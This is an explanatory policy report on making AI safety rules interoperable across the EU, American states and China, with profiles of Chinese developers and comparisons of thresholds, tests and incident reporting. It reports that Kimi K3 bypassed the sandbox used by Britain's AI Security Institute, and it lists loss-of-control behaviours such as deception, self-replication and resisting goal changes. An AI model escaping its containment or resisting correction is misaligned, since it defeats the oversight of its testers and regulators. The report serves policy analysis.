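# Making AI safety approaches work across borders, and working with Chinese AI developers

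## What interoperability means, and who would have to take part

AI safety approaches are interoperable when people working under one country's rules can understand, compare and use safety work done under another's, even if the rules differ. That work includes risk assessments, test results, safety thresholds and incident reports. Interoperability matters because a small number of companies, mainly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, and people everywhere run them. One model can therefore concern several governments, each with its own vocabulary, tests and legal powers.

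On 4 December 2026 Alibaba, the Hangzhou e-commerce and cloud group, released the weights of a model designed to run on users' own machines, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Suppose a hospital in Lyon downloads this one to summarise patient files, and a US cloud company offers it to customers. Three authorities would then have reason to check whether it is safe. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of public AI services in the developer's home country. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models in the EU. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests models for the American government. Each could test the model from scratch.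 If one tried to use another's report instead, it might be unable to, because it would not know what the testers meant by "high risk", which settings they used, or whether the hospital's copy still has the safeguards they saw.

The hospital is hypothetical, but the pattern is common. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek analysis in Spanish, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase among American companies that run Chinese models on local servers. One San Francisco start-up cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax.

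The three authorities could not settle the matter alone. Alibaba holds the training and test records, the cloud company decides which filters run around its copy of the model, and the hospital will probably notice failures first. Standards bodies and testing institutes also have a part. The committee TC260 writes China's national cybersecurity standards, and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions, acts as the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from both countries.

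### Four words that people mix up

Writers on AI governance use "interoperability" loosely. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) splits it into a technical part, meaning systems that work together, and a regulatory part, "the intentional overlap and consistency between rules". A footnote treats harmonisation and interoperability as effectively one concept, a simpler governance landscape. That is adequate for a company counting its compliance costs, but it hides the main difficulty between the United States and China. Neither government is likely to adopt the other's rules, so they still have to work out how much they can exchange while their rules stay different.

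Interoperability means that systems with different rules can use each other's information. A doctor in Madrid can read a blood test from Toronto, even though the two health systems have different laws, because the laboratory has printed the substance, the unit and the method. Harmonisation means making the rules themselves the same, as the EU did when it required one type of charging port on new phones. Under mutual recognition, each side accepts the other's tests or certificates as if they were its own, so someone with a Polish driving licence can drive in Portugal without taking another test. A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, like a chart of British and European shoe sizes, though the matches may be only approximate.

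In October 2023, Singapore's media and technology regulator and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, published a crosswalk between their voluntary AI frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a guide to how a company that adopts one framework can meet the criteria of the other. Mutual recognition requires more than a crosswalk because it also depends on the institutions behind the rules. Partnership on AI (2024) distinguishes policy interoperability, which is how well the provisions line up, from institutional interoperability, which is how well the bodies that apply them can work together. Two agencies can run a test side by side even if their countries' laws have little in common.

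### Where approaches match or fail to match

Six layers of interoperability matter in practice: words and risk categories, thresholds, test methods, accepted evidence, incident reports, and legal effect. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), includes several of them in its account of policy interoperability, from aligned risk categories to mutual recognition. Agreement on one layer doesn't settle the next, as the risk of AI helping with cyberattacks shows.

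Definitions are the easiest part to align. Several regimes, including the EU's, draw their definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Navigating diverse global AI regulation*. Risk categories are harder to align, even among Western jurisdictions. The EU and the state of Colorado classify high-risk uses differently, according to Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability*. The gap with China may be smaller than it looks. "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks," Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI said in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, though in his view they frame and rank those risks differently. Since September 2024, a Chinese safety framework has covered loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts outside human direction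 in a way people cannot readily stop. The EU's term "systemic risk" covers large-scale harm of any kind from the most capable general-purpose models.

Authorities that agree on a category of risk can still disagree about where a framework should set its red line, the level of dangerous capability or behaviour that a model must not cross. In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, together tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing. In a simulated company network, it completed a whole 32-step attack once in ten attempts. On this evidence, K3 would cross a red line set at one completed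 network intrusion but not one set at code execution in a browser.

Even if both settle on the network attack, their results will still depend on the test harness (the software, tools and settings used to run the model). K3 had a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, in a network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Testers with a smaller budget or a better-defended network might see no successful attempts. The prompt also affects scores. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower when the testers left out a prompt that the developer had supplied.

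An authority may not accept even a careful, repeatable test from abroad. It may trust only its own laboratory, or only a third-party evaluation (one designed and run by an organisation other than the developer) from a body it has approved. Britain and the United States shared the work on K3. China's emerging system, as CNA describes it, relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and a foreign assessment does not automatically count in it.

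Incident reports have their own channel because they cover what has happened rather than what a test predicts. In August 2026, according to researchers' account in CNA, K3 bypassed the sandbox, or closed test environment, in which AISI was examining it. On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes. The two sides clearly share this concern, but that does not settle whether an escape inside a laboratory counts as a reportable incident, who would tell whom, or how soon.

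Legal effect comes last, and it depends on statutes, which differ more than the science does. Even if all three authorities in the Lyon case agreed that the model helps intruders, one might order it withdrawn, another might publish a warning, and the third might have no power to do either.

### The thing that the authorities would be testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability then available. Users reach a hosted model only through the developer's website or programming interface. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Many developers release a model both ways, in stages. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own interface on 23 October 2026 and published the weights in early November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Open weights can still come with conditions. Moonshot's licence requires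 a company to sign a separate agreement before offering the model to others as a service if it takes in more than $20 million a year. This requirement could well apply to the cloud company in the Lyon case.

The difference between hosted and downloaded copies matters a lot for safety. The provider of a hosted model can run guardrails (filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that spot misuse), ban users, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published weights, but people who hold them can often undo it easily. CAISI tested downloaded weights of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that tests through the developer's interface might give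 different results, especially for safeguards. Alibaba, the cloud company and the hospital could therefore run three systems with the same name but different protections.

Developers can also weaken a dangerous skill before release, and that change stays in the model wherever it runs. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, but most of the skill seems to remain. According to company figures reported by Metro Libre, the released model solves 81% of the problems on a benchmark called xdev-bench-hard, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version.

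Developers are supposed to inform outsiders about their safety practices through two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does at each level of risk. A system card describes the tests and safeguards for a particular model. An authority would read the framework to learn what the company promised and the card to see what it did for that release.

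### The Chinese developers

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from December 2026, divides Chinese AI companies into technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. It adds that most of them give away their best models. This is more true of the start-ups than of the giants.

| Developer | Ownership | Leading model or family | Release practice |
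|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Hangzhou) | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Flagship hosted only; smaller Qwen4 model open-weight |
| ByteDance (Beijing) | Privately held; the company behind TikTok | Doubao | Flagships hosted; opened a smaller model in 2025 |
| Tencent (Shenzhen) | Listed in Hong Kong | Hunyuan | Mixed; has opened some models since 2024 |
| Baidu (Beijing) | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | ERNIE | Mixed; opened ERNIE 4.5 in 2025 |
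| DeepSeek (Hangzhou) | Start-up that grew out of a hedge fund | V4 series (2026) | Open-weight, also hosted |
| Moonshot AI (Beijing) | Venture-backed start-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Hosted first, weights about two weeks later |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (Beijing) | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | GLM-5.3 (2026) | Open-weight, also hosted |
| MiniMax (Shanghai) | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | M series | Open-weight, also hosted |
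| StepFun (Shanghai) | Venture-backed start-up | Step | Has opened several models since 2025 |

A developer's release practice can change with a single launch. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents the closed flagship as a break with earlier ones, although the research group Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through Alibaba's interface. Alibaba promised smaller open models at the Qwen4-Max launch, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, and delivered one within three weeks.

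All nine count as private-sector companies because of who owns their shares, raises their money and chooses their products, but the state in China can still require a great deal of such firms. According to CNA, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. A foreign institute that treats such a company as a branch of government will miss differences between companies, such as in what Moonshot and Alibaba publish and when. If it assumes that the company can sign whatever it likes, it may end up with an agreement that the company needs official consent to carry out.

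### How far behind the frontier

One reason to include these companies is that their models are close in capability to the best American ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but Chinese companies made most of the recent open-weight models in Epoch's data.

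AISI's July estimate of the gap between open and closed models covers only cyber tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and one released just under seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. It warned that the result can't be extended to other capabilities and doesn't predict whether open models will match the large gains that the leading closed models made in April. In CAISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on cyber tasks and a six-month-old one overall.

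Later estimates are higher. The 16 October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December, reaches about nine months by adding two to Epoch's average of about seven for Chinese models, on the grounds that American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, also gives nine months as a possible lag, citing tighter American limits on chips and new defences against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

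By contrast, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Both kinds of figure can be accurate, because the gap varies by test. On one high-school mathematics benchmark in CAISI's report, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private CAISI software task, they scored 41.7% and 78%, respectively. Averaging over easy public tests makes the gap look smaller, and *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. The post also acknowledges that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosts, which may serve degraded versions of the open models.

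Four to nine months is a fair range for the gap in late 2026, with the upper half better supported for cyber skills. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare before a capability that now has guardrails becomes available without them. If the gap stays the same, a threshold agreed only among American and European developers would hold for roughly that long before a model outside the agreement reached the same capability.

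## How the rules of the EU, the United States and China differ

Different things trigger AI safety duties in the EU, the United States and China. EU law applies to a model once someone places it on the European market. California, New York and Illinois regulate developers that have trained a model above a certain size. China mainly regulates services that a company offers to the public inside the country. A company can therefore have many duties under one system and none under another for the same model.

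The rules of the EU, the United States and China differ in what triggers a duty, who bears it, what that party must test, who sees the results, and what happens after a failure. Every system mixes law and guidance, so it also matters which of the two a rule comes from.

The European and American rules both measure a model's size by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This is commonly estimated by multiplying the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 50 trillion tokens needs about 3×10^25 FLOP, which is three times the EU's main threshold and less than a third of the American one.

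### The EU regulates the model

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind the courts.

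Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or reach match those of the largest models.

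Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect their models against theft. The Act does not specify which tests to run or what score is too dangerous.

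Most of the large Western developers fill in those details with the Code of Practice, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are open to every provider. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories commit to writing a safety framework, examining a specified list of risks, sending the AI Office a report on each model, and reporting serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

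Companies have practical reasons to sign the EU code of practice. The European Commission has promised to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance some other way, and one that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of signing for that chapter.

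No major Chinese developer had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by 9 September 2026. The Commission's list then had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. TechInformed noted the absence of Chinese companies when the Commission published the first list in August 2025. Meta also refused to sign, so Chinese companies are not the only ones that stayed out. Not signing does not exempt any of these companies from the AI Act.

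In the EU, a provider that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and many licences that developers call "open" would probably not qualify. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that make users obtain a separate commercial licence for some uses. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro has a condition of this kind, since it requires a separate agreement from large resellers.

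A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it puts a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers the AI Office's requests. This gives European officials someone in the EU to deal with, which matters a lot when the developer is in Hangzhou or Beijing. Open-source providers are also exempt from this requirement, unless the model has systemic risk.

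A developer can try to stay outside the Act by excluding the EU from its licence. Under the guidelines, if the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. It then takes on the provider's duties, even though it may have no training records and no way to get them.

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall order would do little about weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August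 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### American states regulate the developer

As of the end of September 2026, the United States had no general federal statute on frontier AI. Faveri and colleagues found in late 2025 that no federal law or regulation applied to large language models. State legislatures acted first. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) reports that Congress failed to impose a moratorium on their AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and New York's governor signed a frontier AI law days later, according to National Law Review.

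California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set the pattern for other states. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later training the developer adds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out when discussing the Illinois law. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but state laws still use the threshold. A developer counts as large, and has many more obligations, if it and its affiliates together had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

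SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework but does not prescribe any tests. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them, and uses outside assessors. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. The law does define the catastrophic risks that the developer has to look for. These are risks that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

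Two companies can therefore comply with SB 53 while using different thresholds and tests. A foreign authority can learn from their reports whether each company followed its own plan, but not whether one model is safer than the other.

California requires developers to post a transparency report publicly on or before the release of a new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and the results. A system card that contains the required information can serve as the report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where similar disclosures go directly to regulators. California's Office of Emergency Services does receive some material in confidence, including regular summaries of the risks that large developers find when they use models internally.

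Developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Under the narrow definition of such an incident, loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, undermines the developer's controls, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Kimi K3's reported escape from AISI's sandbox in August would probably not have qualified, whatever the model's size.

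SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but the penalty applies only to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A start-up with revenue below $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it fails to. That could matter for smaller Chinese developers as their training runs grow.

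New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, and both now use thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. The revenue threshold replaced an earlier compute-based test for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The laws still differ in some ways, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, and its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts. Large developers share the cost of the office that supervises them.

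Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It enters into force on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish a framework. From then on, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to mandate such audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check a developer's claims more easily. This format could also help foreign authorities.

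These laws reach foreign companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which means every major frontier developer in the world. This is a law firm's interpretation, and no court decision is cited here to support it. The laws' definitions support it for open-weight models, because "deploy" in all three states includes making a model available for others to copy or modify.

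US states are much less open to foreign paperwork. The "Interoperability" section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, as passed by the Senate) lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated, but not a European or Chinese one. California and New York have comparable clauses for incident reports, also limited to federal rules. A separate Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would count a developer as complying with the bill's safety and security requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's. A clause like that would let a state rely on foreign rules without copying them.

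At federal level, the United States has only a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026; no Chinese company did. It provides for technical controls inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a test method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it adds no regulatory requirements, though it could later be written into law.

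### China regulates the service

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that use generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

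A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC before launch. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. A 2024 technical document from TC260 describes the tests. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions on 31 risks, from political content to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A recommended national standard adopted this approach in November 2025. Both texts are formally guidance, but officials use them to judge filings, so a company can hardly launch without following them.

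These tests focus much more on what a chatbot says to the public than on what it could help an attacker do. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* reported in autumn 2026 that Chinese law did not require companies to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It also described a draft cybercrime law that would require companies to monitor their models and prevent people from using them to write malicious code. If the draft passes, Chinese law will come closer to covering cyberattacks, one of the dangers that European and Californian rules address.

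Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that the Interim Measures cover how companies handle and annotate training data, and that regulators can inspect both the data and the algorithms. A company has these duties because it provides a service to the public. The regulator sees the results, but the company has no general duty to publish them. The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed the filing. If a company breaks the rules, officials can order corrections or suspend the service, and other laws allow fines. If a service offered from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other authorities to block access to it.

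China's other binding rules also apply to the service. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content with hidden data in the file and, in many cases, a mark that users can see. Rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, have applied since July 2026. The December 2025 draft proposed reminders after two hours of continuous use and a security assessment once a service reached a million registered users. Concern about emotional dependence shaped these rules, which have no close match in SB 53.

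China's rules on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) are softer so far. According to Zhao, TC260 released a practice guide in July 2026 on using agents securely, and on 18 September it opened a consultation on a guide for developing them. Neither is a mandatory standard. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which asks developers to check safety during training, is also guidance. Mint is right that the Chinese state imposes many safeguards that American companies adopt voluntarily, but for the most severe risks China also relies heavily on documents without legal force.

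A general AI law could change that. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but in the 2025 plan it replaced the draft with a broader aim to legislate for the healthy development of AI. In September 2026, Zhao still described the Interim Measures as the source of the binding duties.

The service-based approach gives regulators a company to hold responsible and a chance to set conditions just before launch. Open weights weaken both advantages. If a Chinese company uploads a model to a foreign repository, a user in Lyon can download it without using any service in China. Zhao says that simply releasing weights "may not clearly count as providing a service to the public". The exclusion in Article 2 also suggests that the rules may not cover a release abroad.

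The gap remains even if the company also runs a chatbot in China. It will have filed the chatbot with the CAC, but officials will have assessed the chatbot with its filters and labels, not the weights alone. In the EU and California, by contrast, publishing the weights can itself trigger legal duties.

### One open-weight model under all three systems

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP. It offers a chatbot in China and lets people in the EU and California download the weights. The company has no office in Europe or the United States.

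The EU requires the most. The model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the company must notify the Commission and appoint a representative, and it cannot use the open-source exemption. The company must carry out all four tasks under Article 53, as well as the testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security measures under Article 55. It may sign the Code of Practice or show that it complies in another way.

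California requires very little of the company, because the model is at 30% of the SB 53 threshold. The company would have to add more than 7×10^25 FLOP of further training before the statute covered the model. The same is true in New York and Illinois. One older Californian duty probably does apply. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) says that developers who make generative AI publicly available to Californians must post documentation about its training data, and it mentions no compute threshold for this duty.

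In China, the company must complete the security assessment and the filing for its chatbot and label what the chatbot generates. It may have no obligations under China's Interim Measures for the copies that people download in Europe and America.

The company could reuse some of its work. Records of where the training data came from would serve all three systems, although China's regulator receives them in private, the EU requires a public summary on a set template, and California has its own list of items. If a later model passed 10^26 FLOP, a safety framework written for the EU's code could also cover most of what California, New York and Illinois require. The company could also reuse the results in its EU model report, since all three states accept a system card that contains the right information.

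The Chinese security assessment would be much harder to reuse in the EU than the EU tests would be in China, although the EU tests would not replace the Chinese question bank. The Chinese assessment could show the AI Office how the chatbot handles discrimination or private data. But it would provide little information about cyberattacks or biological weapons, and its results would describe the chatbot with its filters on. A Chinese company that prepared only for its home market would have to start the severe-risk testing from scratch.

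The company could face conflicting disclosure rules in the EU and China. The AI Office can demand technical documents, and refusing can lead to a fine. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether the AI Office counts as such a body, but a cautious company would probably ask for approval first, and could miss a European deadline while waiting. The company would face a similar problem in California if it later released a larger model. SB 53 lets developers redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, or to comply with federal or state law, but it does not list a Chinese ban on publication as a ground for redaction.

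The EU and American state rules both leave a gap for modified copies. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model becomes its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute, which for this model is 10^25 FLOP. Removing refusal training takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever publishes an unsafe copy will almost never take on the developer's duties. The American states have a similar gap because this model and its low-compute variants all fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

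The other gap is that, of the three systems, only the EU's would legally require this company to test for the most dangerous capabilities. If the company ignored the AI Act, the Commission could order a withdrawal and impose a fine, but it would struggle to collect the fine from a company with no European assets. The requirement also depends on the compute figure, which the company knows and outsiders can usually only estimate. If the company reported 9×10^24 FLOP, the presumption of systemic risk would not apply, and the Commission would need its own evidence to show otherwise.

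| | EU | California, New York and Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; heavier duties above 10^25 FLOP | Training a model above 10^26 FLOP | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China |
| Who bears it | The provider, through an EU representative if it is based elsewhere | The developer, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | The service provider |
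| What that party must test | Systemic risks, by state-of-the-art methods including adversarial testing | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer sets out in its own framework | Mainly content, data and user protection; no legal duty to test for chemical or biological weapons risk |
| Who sees the results | Mainly the AI Office; the public gets a training-data summary | The public, in summary; state offices get incident and internal-use reports | The CAC and other regulators |
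| What happens on failure | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Up to $1 million in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | No launch, orders to correct, suspension, or penalties under other laws |
| Main dates | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | California since January 2026; New York and Illinois from January 2027, with Illinois audits from 2028 | Interim Measures since August 2023; labelling since September 2025 |
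| Guidance and voluntary commitments | Code of Practice; Commission guidelines | White House accord of September 2026 | TC260's framework, agent guides and recommended standards |
| Duties for the 3×10^25 FLOP model | Full systemic-risk duties | Probably only training-data documentation, in California | Filing, assessment and labelling for the chatbot; possibly nothing for weights released abroad |

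## Whether risk categories and thresholds can be matched

Chinese, European and American safety frameworks name much the same severe risks, but their thresholds are hard to convert from one framework to another. Similar descriptions of a harm, such as a cyberattack carried out with AI, are enough to match categories, but matching thresholds also requires the same scale and the same point on it at which a developer has to act. The policy DeepSeek published in December 2026 uses a scale that moves whenever a rival releases a stronger model.

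### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and is used for both food safety and national security. English translators render it as "cybersecurity" in the full name of TC260 and as "safety" in the title of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Chinese officials also use it for political security, which includes the Communist Party's hold on power, and for content security, which means keeping forbidden material away from the public.

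In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a retrained version of a DeepSeek model. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reported that "safe" meant the model would not produce toxic speech, politically sensitive content or incitement to break the law. Its makers claimed that it blocked nearly all of 14 common threats. An official in London who saw only the name might expect it to refuse to help design a pathogen, but these claims give little information about whether it would.

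Cases like this support the sceptical argument that officials in Washington and Beijing could sign a joint statement on "AI safety" while one side mainly meant preventing catastrophes and the other mainly meant controlling content. The agreement would break down when someone tried to write a test for it. A Korean commentary in OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, comes close to this view, arguing that Americans see AI risk as technology escaping human control, whereas the Chinese government sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society.

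Both "safe" and "security" are standard translations of anquan, so people reading official statements in English can't tell which dangers either word refers to. On 15 September 2026, for example, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was holding on to "the bottom line of security" and would ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). But he also called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", which is much more specific.

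The ambiguity that sceptics point to matters much less when Chinese texts name particular dangers, as recent ones do. Loss of control is the best example. According to the Beijing News reporter 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek defines it as a state in which people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. The definition covers self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and creating or improving AI systems autonomously. The EU's Code of Practice lists misalignment with human intent or values, then the same seven behaviours in the same order. DeepSeek's definition almost certainly comes from the Code or from a text based on it.

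The sceptics are therefore right to distrust joint declarations and product names, but their argument doesn't apply to definitions this detailed. They could still make the weaker claim that two governments may name the same danger but put very different amounts of effort into it. China's binding tests, for example, still concentrate on content.

### What TC260 changed in Framework 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. The committee prepared it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Version 3.0 keeps the earlier structure, which classifies risks, then sets out technical responses, then governance measures.

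Version 1.0, from 2024, covered inherent risks, which arise from the models, data and systems themselves, and application risks, which arise from their use. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added wider effects on jobs and ethics. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in that version about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

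The largest structural change in 3.0 is that agents and physical AI, such as robots, now have their own entries among the application risks. OhmyNews cites Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, who explains that what an agent computes online can now affect the physical world. An appendix sets out how to manage an agent from start to finish. The operator gives it a unique identity and the fewest permissions it needs, requires a person to approve high-risk actions, and at the end revokes its credentials and clears any processes still running.

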